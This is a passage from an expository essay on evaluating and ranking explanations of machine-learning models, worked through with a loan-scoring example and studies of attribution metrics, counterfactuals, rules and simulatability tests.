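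The two sides agree more than they first appear to, because the defenders accept that someone could explain 99.9% of the loss and still miss something dangerous. The danger could lie in the remaining 0.1% or in something added outside ordinary training, such as a planted backdoor. The critics' point about guarantees seems right, since an average over test inputs gives almost no weight to rare ones. An examiner worried about unusual applicants could deliberately choose some and report the share explained for them separately, but this works only for the kinds of applicant the examiner thinks to include.

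## Measuring explanations of the same type

Suppose two tools each explain our applicant's score by comparing it with the average applicant's. Each outputs three numbers, one per feature, so an examiner can run the same test on both and compare the results. If one tool returned a counterfactual instead, the test would have no list of numbers to work on. Many metrics depend on an explanation's form. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics they found into 41 groups, 19 of which suit only one type of explanation.

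When two tools produce explanations of the same form, an examiner can score both. But the better explanation may not get the better score, and which one scores higher often depends on the metric.

### Replacing features

A common way to test an attribution is to replace the features it ranks as important and see how much the output changes. For our applicant, the attribution against the average applicant is −3 for debts, −2 for income and −1 for years in the job. An examiner can replace the applicant's values with the average applicant's in that order and record the score after each step. The table also shows the reverse order, which a bad attribution might give.

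| Order of replacement | Start | One replaced | Two replaced | All replaced | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts, income, years | 5 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 26 |
| Years, income, debts | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 22 |

The area lies under the line that joins the four scores. For the first order it is (5 + 8)/2 + (8 + 10)/2 + (10 + 11)/2 = 26. A larger area means the score recovered sooner, so the attribution gave the highest ranks to the features that hurt the applicant most. Across all possible orders, the area ranges from 22 to 26.

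Two tests for images do much the same with pixels. The Deletion test replaces the most important pixels first and measures how quickly the model's score for its answer falls. The Insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image, restores the most important pixels first, and measures how quickly the score rises.

The loan version has two weaknesses. It uses only the order of the features, so a tool that reported −300 for debts would still get 26. It also fails if the examiner can see only the decision, as with the 500 trees, because replacing any one of the three features turns the refusal into an approval, so every order gets the same result.

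Other tests also use the sizes of the attributions. Faithfulness correlation replaces sets of features and checks whether the attributions correlate with the resulting changes in the score. Replacing income, debts and years one at a time raises our applicant's score by 2, 3 and 1, exactly as the attribution implies, so the correlation is perfect. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) chose a similar test, the Faithfulness Estimate, as well suited to tabular data. The estimate ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the attributions fully match the model's behaviour.

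### Counterfactuals, rules and surrogates

Counterfactuals are usually judged on whether the change reverses the decision (validity), how large the change is (distance) and how many features it involves. To add up changes in different units, an examiner might divide each one by how much that feature typically varies among applicants. Suppose the typical variation is 20,000 in income, one debt and five years in the job.

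| Change offered to our applicant | New score | Valid | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more year in the job | 6 | Yes | 1 | 0.2 |
| An extra 5,000 of income | 6 | Yes | 1 | 0.25 |
| One debt fewer | 8 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| One debt fewer and one more year | 9 | Yes | 2 | 1.2 |
| An extra 4,000 of income | 5.8 | No | 1 | 0.2 |

Validity comes first because an invalid suggestion, like the last one, is useless to the applicant, however small the change. Among the valid suggestions, one more year in the job is the smallest change. But if years in the job typically varied by only two, one more year would have a distance of 0.5, and the extra income would be the smallest change. Dembinsky and colleagues also list metrics for whether the changed case resembles real ones and whether a person could act on the suggestion. For example, an applicant who needs the money next month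 may prefer paying off a debt to working another year.

For a rule, examiners can measure coverage (the share of cases it applies to), agreement (how often the model does what the rule says in those cases) and length. The lender's rule about income, debts and years has three conditions, covers 40 of last month's 200 applicants and agrees with the model on all of them. Suppose dropping the income condition gives a rule that covers 60 applicants, of whom the lender refused 54. This rule is shorter and covers 30% of applicants instead of 20%, but its agreement falls from 100% to 90%. Even with these measurements, examiners can't say which rule is better without deciding how much an error matters.

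A surrogate model covers every case, so agreement with the original model matters most. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, define surrogate fidelity for decisions as

fidelity = number of cases on which the two models agree / number of cases

They separately measure how much accuracy the surrogate loses. The two results can differ greatly. Suppose the 500 trees and a surrogate each predict repayment correctly for 80% of applicants but make their mistakes on different people. The surrogate loses no accuracy, but the two models agree on only 60% of applicants. This surrogate might satisfy a lender who wants to replace the trees, but it should not satisfy someone who wants to know why the trees refused an applicant.

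### How often the metrics disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, drew attention to how often explanation methods contradict one another. Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% said they encountered such disagreements in their day-to-day work. They called for principled metrics for distinguishing reliable explanations from unreliable ones. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead tried training models so that the methods disagree less about them. This spares users some confusion, but two methods that agree can still both be wrong.

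Metrics could settle such disagreements only if different metrics gave similar rankings. Sarpong and Commey cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular faithfulness metrics correlate weakly with one another, and that the method one metric ranks highest is often ranked lowest by another.

The largest test of this is *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024). It applied 17 attribution and attention methods to images, 3D scans and point clouds, and scored them with 20 metrics, covering 7,560 combinations. The metrics fell into three groups: faithfulness, robustness (whether an explanation stays stable under small changes) and complexity. All 17 methods produce the same form of explanation, a map of which parts of the input mattered.

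On images, one attention-based method came first out of 17 on three faithfulness metrics and last on another. Occlusion, which covers parts of an image and measures how the output changes, came second on faithfulness correlation and sixteenth on pixel flipping, another replacement test. Klein and colleagues also checked whether the metrics in a group agreed on a method's rank significantly better than random rankings would. The metrics met this standard in a large majority of cases for three methods, but in only about 27% of cases for four others, including Occlusion.

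Expected Gradients was consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and robustness, although it ranked last on images in the complexity metrics. The rankings of methods generally held across datasets and model designs within one kind of data, but changed a lot between kinds of data. A lender therefore can't assume that the best method for images is also the best for loan applications.

Agreement between metrics doesn't prove them right either. The complexity metrics almost always agreed, but Klein and colleagues distrust them because the metrics treat each pixel separately and so give worse scores to maps that highlight one compact region. The researchers thought such maps looked simpler than the ones that scored better.

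### Metrics that test different claims

Some of the disagreement arises because the metrics test different claims. The loan formula's coefficients (2, −3 and 1) and our attribution (−2, −3 and −1) both give one number per feature. Infidelity, another popular metric, multiplies each number by the change in its feature and compares the total with the change in the score. The coefficients pass this test perfectly because they are the exact effects of adding one unit to each feature. The attribution fails because it doesn't describe those effects. On faithfulness correlation, however, the attribution scores a perfect 1 when we replace features one at a time, while the coefficients score only about 0.76.

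In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) rewrite eight faithfulness metrics in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result in each comparison, and how to combine the results. They argue that the metrics share the idea that an explanation should be accurate about the model's behaviour, but that this idea doesn't specify what the explanation means. For example, a list of important features might mean that the decision depends on those features, or that they would be enough to produce it.

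They give an example of an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the model's measure of risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, so a letter with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Another letter might name the short credit history and late payments. Two standard tests rank these letters in opposite orders:

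| Letter names | Drop in risk if we remove these problems | Risk that remains if we keep only these |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Short credit history and late payments | 7 | 3 |

The middle column tests comprehensiveness, which is how much the result depends on the named features, and the second letter does better on it. The last column tests sufficiency, which is how much of the result the named features produce by themselves, and the first letter does better on it.

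Shanklin and colleagues think the choice should depend on what the letter is for. If the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, correcting that entry alone would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting the entry behind either reason in the first letter. But the first letter gives the applicant no reason to check that entry. Ranking features by what each would change alone doesn't always work, however. If a penalty applies whenever *either* of two problems is present, fixing just one changes nothing, so the ranking would assign no importance to either.

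How best to combine metrics depends on whether they measure the same quantity. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several metrics and reporting where the results disagree, which seems sensible. Klein and colleagues also average each method's ranks across metrics and report how widely the ranks vary. If the metrics are imperfect measures of one quantity, averaging should help cancel their errors. But if Shanklin and colleagues are right that metrics often measure different quantities, the average is harder to interpret, and someone with a particular use in mind would do better to pick the metric that fits it.

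### Altered inputs

Two examiners can use the same metric and get opposite rankings if they use different replacement values. Suppose an examiner takes the replacement values from the borderline applicant, who has an income of 4, two debts and four years in the job. Replacing debts and then income doesn't change the score, because our applicant already has those values, so the scores run 5, 5, 5, 6 and the area is 15.5. The reverse order gives 5, 6, 6, 6 and an area of 17.5, which reverses the ranking we got with the average applicant's values.

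In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved that this happens with linear models in general. The best attributions multiply each coefficient by the feature's value if the test replaces features with zeros, but are based on the coefficients alone if it adds random noise instead. In an experiment with a standard image classifier, over 15 attribution methods and more than 2,000 images, the Deletion ranking depended heavily on what replaced the pixels. A developer could exploit this by choosing the replacement that favours their own method.

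Even if the examiner fixes the replacement values in advance, replacing features can produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. With zeros, our applicant might become someone with no income who has spent three years in a job. The 500 trees match the formula only for realistic applicants, so their decision on this one could be almost anything, and would be little help in explaining why they refused a real person. If the output changes, the examiner can't tell whether it changed because the model lost important information or because the input was unrealistic.

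Picard and colleagues found that testing on images unlike the training data can make a metric look better than it is. Insertion gave more stable rankings than Deletion across 11 ways of replacing parts of the image, but about 80% of its score came from such images. An attribution could score well just by making the image look normal again quickly.

More realistic replacements don't always help. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and a program fills in whatever part of the picture we remove. If we remove the snow, the program will probably paint in more snow, so the feature the classifier relies on will still be there. Picard and colleagues found that the existing replacements they tested either left information behind or produced unusual images. They designed a replacement that gave a better compromise, but it has to be computed separately for each model and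 doesn't remove the trade-off.

### Models with a known right answer

The other basic difficulty is that the correct explanation is usually unknown. *XAI-Units* (2025), which tests attribution methods the way programmers test small units of code, points out that ordinary metrics therefore give only a rough indication of how a method compares with others.

One solution is to look for cases where a good explanation would have to change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones and compared the explanations before and after. We could do the same with the loan formula by changing its coefficients from 2, −3 and 1 to −1, 4 and 2. Measured against the average applicant, our applicant's correct attributions would change from −2, −3 and −1 to 1, 4 and −2. A tool that still gave the old numbers could not have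 been describing the formula. Adebayo and colleagues also proposed training a new model after shuffling the labels in the training data, which for a lender would mean randomly reassigning who repaid.

According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, these tests showed that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were independent of the model's parameters and training data, although both had done well on other metrics. The tests can expose a bad method, but a bad method can also pass them. For example, a tool that reversed the sign of every contribution would pass, because its wrong numbers would change whenever the model did.

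A stronger test is to build a model whose workings are known and compare each explanation with the correct one. In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) set the parameters of a small image classifier by hand. It classifies an image by which simple patterns are present or absent, so they could trace how much each pixel contributed. They scored 14 attribution methods from 0 to 1 against these known contributions. Integrated Gradients did best, with 0.93, compared with 0.43 for LIME and 0.33 for Grad-CAM, a popular method for images.

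Brandt and colleagues also ran the usual metrics on the same explanations, so their results can be compared with the known answers. Guided Backpropagation scored highest of the 14 methods on insertion, at 0.95, just ahead of Integrated Gradients at 0.92, and the two tied on deletion. But Guided Backpropagation scored only 0.64 against the known answers. A version of faithfulness correlation put the two in the right order, with 0.61 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.76 for Integrated Gradients. This is one small artificial model, but it shows that an explanation can do very well on a replacement test and still be wrong about many pixels.

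Brandt and colleagues also had to make choices when defining the known answers. They counted the pixels that contributed to the score of the correct class, but they could have counted those that would have contributed if changed. Where either of two patterns was enough for a class and both were present, they divided the credit between them. Integrated Gradients may also have had an advantage, because it compares the image with a darker one, which suits classes that require a pattern to be present. None of the methods fully explained a classification that depended on a pattern being absent.

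Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up realism so that the correct explanations would be known. A method that explains a hand-built classifier correctly may do worse on a large trained network, but failing on the simple model is a good reason to doubt the method. A lending examiner could build several formulas and small sets of trees with known rules, including some in which two features matter only in combination, and test explanation tools on these before trying them on the real model.

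### When a ranking is justified

Explanations of the same type can be ranked, but only for a particular purpose and under fixed test conditions. When comparing attributions, evaluators have to match their question, form, scope and baseline. They also have to test them on the same model and cases, using the same replacement values if the test replaces features. The metric has to test the claim readers will take from the explanation. For counterfactuals, evaluators need to agree on a scale for distance, and for rules, on how much extra coverage justifies an additional error.

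For our applicant's score, the examiner can check both tools against the loan formula. With the 500 trees, the examiner would first have to specify how to divide credit for a yes-or-no decision. If both tools are meant to report Shapley values for that decision, with the average applicant as the baseline, the correct answer is again known (−1/3 for each feature), and the tool that comes closer to it is better at that task. If the tools divide credit by different rules, a better score on one metric may only mean that a tool follows the rule that metric uses.

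The best-scoring method may also still be poor. Klein and colleagues compared methods with one another but didn't try to establish how faithful any of them was, and Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics come with a clear threshold for a good explanation. Including a list of random numbers in the comparison would help, since a method that can't reliably beat it is of no use to an applicant, even if it beats every other method.

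## Whether one score can rank explanations of different types

By the earlier calculations, an attribution that lists debts and income is 83% complete, and the lender's rule is 40% complete. These percentages don't show that the attribution explains more, because the first is a share of one applicant's points, the second is a share of last month's refusals, and we have no way to convert one into the other.

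### The rescaling argument

The case against comparing the two numbers has four steps:

1. Each type of explanation has its own measure of completeness, such as the share of a gap for attributions and the share of cases for rules.
2. The evidence fixes only the order within each type. Anyone can check that naming debts and income explains more of the gap than naming debts alone, or that one rule covers more refusals than another.
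3. Any increasing rescaling of a measure, meaning any replacement that keeps this order, therefore fits the evidence equally well.
4. Some rescalings of one type's measure reverse the order between types, so the evidence can't tell us which type's explanation is more complete.

Raising the attribution measure to the sixth power is one such rescaling:

| Explanation | Original score | Attributions raised to the sixth power |
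|---|---|---|
| Attribution: debts | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Attribution: debts and income | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Attribution: debts, income and years | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rule | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The three attributions rank in the same order in both columns, but the one that names debts and income ranks above the rule in one column and below it in the other.

A share of points carries more information than an order, since 3 points out of 6 is exactly half, but that doesn't make half of one applicant's gap equal to half of last month's refusals. The sixth power is contrived, but ordinary choices can also reverse a ranking. For instance, statisticians report both correlations and their squares. An attribution with a faithfulness correlation of 0.6 would rank above a rule with a score of 0.40, but would rank below it if the correlation were squared to 0.36.

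A single score need not keep a complete attribution at 100%, above every incomplete rule. The attribution accounts for all of one applicant's gap but none of the other 99 refusals, so it is complete only as an answer to its own question.

If explainability consists of type and completeness, the result is a partial order, which is a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. Write t for an explanation's type and c for its completeness, counting only what is true of the model:

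(t, c) ranks above (t′, c′) if and only if t = t′ and c > c′

Here, explanations are of the same type only if they share the same question, form, scope and baseline. Being unranked is different from being tied. If the rule tied with both the 83% attribution and the 50% attribution, those two would also tie with each other, and they don't.

This order still allows some comparisons between whole systems. If two lenders both send an attribution and a rule, and one lender's attribution is more complete while the rules are equally complete, that lender ranks higher. If one lender has the better attribution and the other has the better rule, the order can't be used to rank them.

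### Porcedda's single score

Porcedda (2023), in *Interpretability Is Not Explainability*, proposes the kind of number that this argument rules out:

explainability = interpretability × completeness × understandability

Each factor is at most 1, and the words have special meanings. A system is interpretable if someone can identify a relation between its inputs and outputs, so a model with accessible workings gets 1. Completeness is how closely the explanation adheres to that relation. Understandability depends on the explanation's complexity, ω, and on the complexity the reader can tolerate, ω_b:

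understandability = exp(−(ω / 3ω_b)²)

Porcedda calculates a rule's complexity by dividing the number of conditions by the number of different features they use, then multiplying by the number of conditions minus one. The lender's rule has three conditions on three features, so its complexity is (3/3) × 2 = 2. For a reader who can tolerate a complexity of 2, its understandability is about 0.9. If its completeness is 40%, the rule's explainability is 1 × 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36.

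Porcedda combines two explanations with scores E₁ and E₂ as follows:

total = E₁ + E₂ − E₁E₂

Two explanations that score 0.5 and 0.4 get a combined score of 0.5 + 0.4 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.7. The same formula gives the probability that at least one of two independent events happens, and it doesn't adjust for what the explanations have in common. Two copies of a letter that scores 0.5 would together get 0.75, and ten copies would get 0.999. Porcedda does suggest limiting the number of explanations in future work.

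Another formula also fits Porcedda's requirements. The total must not depend on the order of the explanations, must be at least as high as the better score and at most 1, must equal one score if the other is zero, and must not fall when a score rises. (E₁ + E₂) / (1 + E₁E₂) satisfies all of these but gives 0.75 instead of 0.7.

The larger problem is putting different types of explanation on a common scale. Porcedda trains a classifier on the Iris dataset of flower measurements and extracts rules with an average complexity of 3. Because the model is open to inspection and the rules count as complete, their explainability is just their understandability. Porcedda then adds a chart of SHAP values. To score it, he keeps the features that SHAP ranks highest, replaces the others with random values from the data, and records the classifier's accuracy as he keeps more features. The area under the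 resulting accuracy curve is 0.69, which he uses as "a proxy for Explainability" and combines with the score for the rules.

One number measures how hard the rules are to read, and the other measures how accurate the classifier remains when some of its features are hidden. They are not on a common scale, even though both lie between 0 and 1. Even a useless ranking of features would score above zero, because a classifier with random inputs still gets some cases right. The chart's score also does not account for whether the reader can understand the chart. In Porcedda's main case, a system that recommends educational resources, the area is 0.81, and he reports a total explainability of at least 0.81 no matter how little complexity the reader can tolerate.

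Porcedda offers a second formula for understandability, 1 − tanh²(ω / 3ω_b), because it meets the same conditions as the first. It rescales the first formula's scores, so both formulas rank rules in the same order. But for rules with a complexity of 3 and a reader who tolerates a complexity of 1, the first formula gives 0.37 and the second gives 0.42. An explanation of another type that scored 0.40 would rank above these rules under the first formula but below them under the second.

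### Prediction as a common measure

A much better way to compare types is to measure explanation utility, which is how much an explanation improves people's predictions of the model. For example, a researcher could compare loan officers who read attributions with loan officers who read rules. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training language models to explain themselves consistently, adopts this view of what makes an explanation useful. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, call simulatability a "useful common ground for comparing explanation types".

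The rescaling argument does not apply to such a test, because attributions and rules now share one measure. Raising the officers' accuracy to the sixth power applies to both groups, so their order stays the same. Some metrics can therefore rank explanations of different types, and researchers have used them for years.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran an early and careful test of this kind. They collected 2,166 predictions from undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some students predicted how a model would classify film reviews, and others predicted whether a model would classify a person's income as above or below $50,000 based on personal records.

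In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs on new cases, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw one case with the model's output and predicted the output for an altered version of that case, first without an explanation and then with one. Hase and Bansal kept the test cases separate from the explained ones in the forward test, and balanced the cases so that guessing the true answer would not help. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the explanations.

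| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (feature weights) | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor (rules) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype (similar cases) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary (steps to a different output) | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME on income records and Prototype in the counterfactual test made a statistically significant difference. The combined explanations had the largest gain on film reviews and the smallest on income records, where LIME rose from fourth place to first. The margins of error were around 10 points, so much of this reordering could be chance. Prototype also comes with its own model, so its participants were presumably predicting a slightly different system from the other participants. People's ratings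 of the explanations did not reliably indicate which ones helped them.

### ALMANACS

Because testing people is slow and expensive, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) replaced them with a language model in *ALMANACS*, a benchmark that compares different types of explanation on the same task. They argue that a fully faithful and complete explanation would let its reader predict the model's behavior accurately, so helping with prediction is necessary for both properties. But it isn't sufficient for understanding. They note that an explanation method could copy the model's parameters, which would allow perfect prediction with very little comprehension.

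The benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions on 12 safety-related topics, including hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and power seeking. Each topic has 15 templates. A template describes a situation with five blanks, and each blank has 15 possible phrases. Every template produces 500 training questions and 50 test questions, and some phrases appear only in the test questions. Mills and colleagues chose questions without objectively correct answers, because an explanation that only taught the subject could otherwise help someone predict a model that usually answers correctly. They also selected templates on which simple statistical prediction did badly.

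They tested two fairly small language models, flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl and vicuna-7b-v1.3, and recorded the probability that each would answer yes. GPT-4 then had to predict this probability for each test question. It received the ten most similar training questions with the model's answers and, except in the control condition, an explanation of each answer. It never saw an explanation for the test question, which might have given away the answer.

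Mills and colleagues compared four explanation methods:

- The counterfactual method showed a similar question to which the model gave a clearly different answer, with the probability of yes at least 0.2 higher or lower.
- Rationalizations were reasons the model wrote when asked to explain its answer step by step.
- The attention method listed the 25 words or word fragments to which the model's final layer gave the most weight.
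- Integrated Gradients produced a list of the same kind from its attributions.

They scored the predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the model's and increases as the two differ more, so lower scores are better.

| What GPT-4 received | flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl | vicuna-7b-v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Counterfactuals | 0.09 | 0.08 |
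| Rationalizations | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

None of the methods reliably improved on having no explanations. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method that used neither explanations nor GPT-4, came close, with 0.11 and 0.09. There were gains on some topics, such as sycophancy, where counterfactuals reduced the divergence for flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl's answers from 0.19 to 0.15. But rationalizations raised it from 0.12 to 0.27 for vicuna-7b-v1.3's answers about situational awareness.

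To check whether GPT-4 was simply bad at using explanations, Mills and colleagues replaced the language model being explained with a formula of five weighted terms, like our loan formula, and wrote explanations they knew were informative. GPT-4's divergence fell from 0.54 with no explanation to 0.30 with a vague description of which terms mattered, and to 0.16 with the actual weights. So GPT-4 could use a good explanation, at least of a simple model.

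Mills and colleagues also gave a sample of the questions to ten people, who each worked for 40 hours. Overall, no method clearly helped them either. But on hiring decisions, rationalizations and lists of important words helped the people and not GPT-4. The researchers conclude that the benchmark should supplement human tests, not replace them.

### Later tests with language models

More recent tests have found larger differences between types. Hong and Roth used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same passage. A language model answered both questions. A second model, GPT-5-mini, then saw one of the answers, with or without an explanation of it, and had to predict the other. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, naming the most influential sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 16.9 points, while naming the most influential word or phrase lowered it by 0.3. Reasons that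 the model wrote after answering raised it by 3.2 points, and its step-by-step working raised it by 24.0.

So this test does rank explanations of different types. Attributions that name sentences rank above the model's after-the-fact reasons, but those that name words rank below them. Ranking all "attributions" as one group against "written reasons" would hide this difference.

Some of the help may also have little to do with the model being explained. Llama's working still raised accuracy by 18.2 points on average when Hong and Roth used it to predict the other models' answers. The working apparently supplied mostly information about the questions.

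*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* found related problems in tests that use attributions, written reasons and concept explanations. The tests included equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs, so always giving the true answer would score 0.5. Yet the predicting models scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only a task description and the class names. Explanations of all three types added little, though this pattern of small gains reversed with one predictor, Llama-3.1-8B.

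Researchers sometimes hide the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" to prevent this. The paper therefore tested explanations that only revealed what each label stood for. These beat every real concept method, although they contained no information about how the model worked. For the loan model, this would be like ranking a letter first because it explained that "Outcome 0" means refusal.

### Which task, and which reader

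Even a well-designed prediction test ranks explanations only for particular cases and readers. For example, the table compares the lender's rule with the letter that lists all three counterfactuals (one more year in the job, one fewer debt, or an extra 5,000 of income). It shows which of six other applicants' decisions follow directly from each.

| Income, debts, years | Score | Decision | Follows from the rule | Follows from the counterfactuals |
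|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2 | −1 | Refused | Yes | No |
| 2, 2, 1 | −1 | Refused | Yes | No |
| 4, 4, 3 | −1 | Refused | Yes | No |
| 4, 2, 4 | 6 | Approved | No | Yes |
| 4, 1, 3 | 8 | Approved | No | Yes |
| 4.5, 2, 3 | 6 | Approved | No | Yes |

An examiner who tests readers only on the refused applicants will rank the rule first, but one who tests them only on the approved applicants will rank the counterfactuals first, even though the measure and the explanations are the same.

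The ranking also depends on what the reader already knows. A loan officer may know that a lower income, more debts and fewer years in the job never help an applicant. The three refused applicants are no better than ours on any of these features, so the officer can predict their refusals from our applicant's without reading the rule. On the full list of six, the counterfactuals are therefore more useful to this officer than the rule, although a reader without this knowledge would learn three decisions from either explanation.

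Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, build this dependence into their measure. They value an explanation by how much it is expected to improve performance on a specified decision task. One version measures the effect on real people, and another gives the best performance that any agent could achieve with the explanation. The second version removes differences between readers but still requires a specified task. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses simulatability to measure usefulness and does not claim that it measures everything an explanation should do.

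Changing the test can also change the result in practice. Hong and Roth trained small models to imitate the larger models' answers, with and without explanations in the training material. The gains from step-by-step working agreed fairly well with those in the first test, but for attributions the agreement was weaker or negative. An explanation that helped a reader immediately therefore did not always help when used for training.

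Prediction tests measure how much an explanation increases a model's interpretability, as defined here, for a given reader. Lenders have good reason to want that measurement, but it does not show how much of the model's behaviour the explanation accounts for, because the reader may already know part of what the explanation says or fail to use the rest.

### Translating one type into another

Another objection is that we could translate all explanations into one type and compare them, which sometimes works. Our applicant has one unit less income than the average applicant, one more debt and one year less in the job, and the attributions are −2, −3 and −1. A reader who knows that the model is linear can divide each attribution by the corresponding difference to recover the coefficients 2, −3 and 1. With the applicant's score and the approval line, the reader can then work out every counterfactual.

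Whether the reader can recover a feature's coefficient depends on the baseline, however. If the baseline is the borderline applicant who has the same income as ours, income's attribution and the difference in income are both 0, so the reader can't recover income's coefficient. And if the model isn't linear, the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that attributions may not reveal even whether a small change in a feature would raise or lower the score.

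Inferring an attribution from a counterfactual is harder still. The sentence "one debt fewer would have brought approval" would be true if removing a debt added 1 point to our applicant's score, or 3, or 10, so nobody can recover the attribution of −3 from it. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, cite user studies in which laypeople often inferred feature attributions from counterfactuals. They also describe the opposite mistake, in which a patient learns that cholesterol contributed most to a predicted risk of heart attack and concludes that lowering it would be enough.

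When an explanation of one type can be translated into another type without loss, the two can be compared even though the partial order doesn't rank them. A reader could derive the counterfactuals from the loan formula, but not the formula from the counterfactuals. It therefore seems reasonable to call the formula more complete, though only in terms of what a reader could derive in principle.

### Measuring information

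Information theory might seem to offer a neutral unit. Xuan and colleagues define the information richness H(X) of an explanation X as the amount of intelligible information it conveys about the model. They then define how much new information an explanation Y adds to it:

information gain = H(Y) − I(X;Y)

Here I(X;Y) is the information the two explanations share. Unlike Porcedda's formula for combining scores, this one subtracts the shared information, so a second copy of a letter adds nothing. Xuan and colleagues use it to choose pairs of explanations. They think rules and counterfactuals overlap too much, counterfactuals and overall feature importance have too little in common, and counterfactuals and attributions of the same decision make a good pair.

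The symbols come from information theory, but the paper doesn't give a formula for H. It says richness depends on the number of features, the explanation's size and form, and how it is presented, and suggests measures such as length or the number of new concepts. A researcher would still have to decide how many words equal one bar in a chart, so the problem of comparing different types of explanation remains. Xuan and colleagues leave testing with users to future work.

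We can do better by measuring information about the model's decisions. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question is worth one bit if both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. For a reader who has no idea about any of the six applicants, the rule and the counterfactuals are each worth 3 bits. They share no information about these six decisions, so together they are worth 6. (Porcedda's formula would give each a score of 0.5 and the pair only 0.75, although the pair settles every case.)

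Bits are a common unit for explanations of different types, and the KL divergence in ALMANACS belongs to the same family of measures. But the result depends on the list of applicants and on what the reader already believes. On this list, the rule gives the loan officer 0 bits of information and the counterfactuals give 3.

### Several scores instead of one

Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" Is Not a Technical Term*, reject a single metric for a different reason. They argue that people use explanations for different purposes, a view close to Yao's pluralism. In their example, a self-driving car hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car processed its inputs, a passenger that it hit the wall to save a life, and a court who is responsible for the damage.

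They propose something like a nutrition label, which would state an explanation's purpose and give separate scores for interpretability, accuracy, elaborateness (its level of detail) and faithfulness. The scores wouldn't have to be combined, but people could still misuse the label by comparing a rule's 85% for faithfulness with an attribution's 85%, when the two figures came from different tests. Their suggestion that people affected by a decision need only low faithfulness also seems wrong for lending, because our applicant may spend a year acting on the letter.

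Sun (2026) also concludes, in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, that no single form of explanation or metric is enough for every task. Sun compares highlighted words, written explanations and step-by-step reasoning, and distinguishes whether an explanation is faithful from whether it seems understandable and whether it helps people achieve their goals. These goals vary, which is good evidence that one score would leave something out, though it doesn't prove that nobody could construct one.

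In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask how to choose between two competing explanations of a network in mechanistic interpretability. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework draws on four approaches from the philosophy of science: the Bayesian approach, those of Thomas Kuhn and David Deutsch, and one based on general laws. They use it to assess four methods, including compact proofs, which turn an account of a network into a short formal proof about its performance. They favour compact proofs because the method takes many of the virtues into account, and they find that current methods often neglect virtues such as simplicity and unification.

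Researchers can rank one explanation above another using only a list of virtues if the first is at least as good on every virtue and better on at least one. If one explanation is simpler and the other unifies more, they also have to decide how much each virtue matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that researchers still need to define explanatory simplicity clearly, so even comparing explanations on a single virtue may be difficult.

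### The claim that survives

Prediction tests can rank explanations of different types, but completeness scores from separate types can't establish such a ranking. Ranking explanations across types requires either a case in which a reader could derive one explanation from the other, or a shared test with a stated task, audience and set of cases. A ranking from such a test applies to that task and audience, and extending it to others needs new evidence.

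The partial order ranks explanations only when their types match. It should also rank one explanation above another of a different type if the second can be derived from the first but the first can't be derived from the second. Most pairs will remain unranked, including the attribution and the rule at the start of this section.

Ranking those two would not help our applicant much anyway. The attribution includes debts and income but leaves out years in the job, even though one more year would be enough to get the loan. From the rule, the applicant might conclude that raising income just above 4 would work, but an income of 4.1 gives a score of only 8.2 − 6 + 3 = 5.2, and the lender would refuse the loan again. The sentence about one more year in the job explains less about the lender's other decisions than the rule does, but it is the one the applicant can use.

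## Language models that state their own reasons

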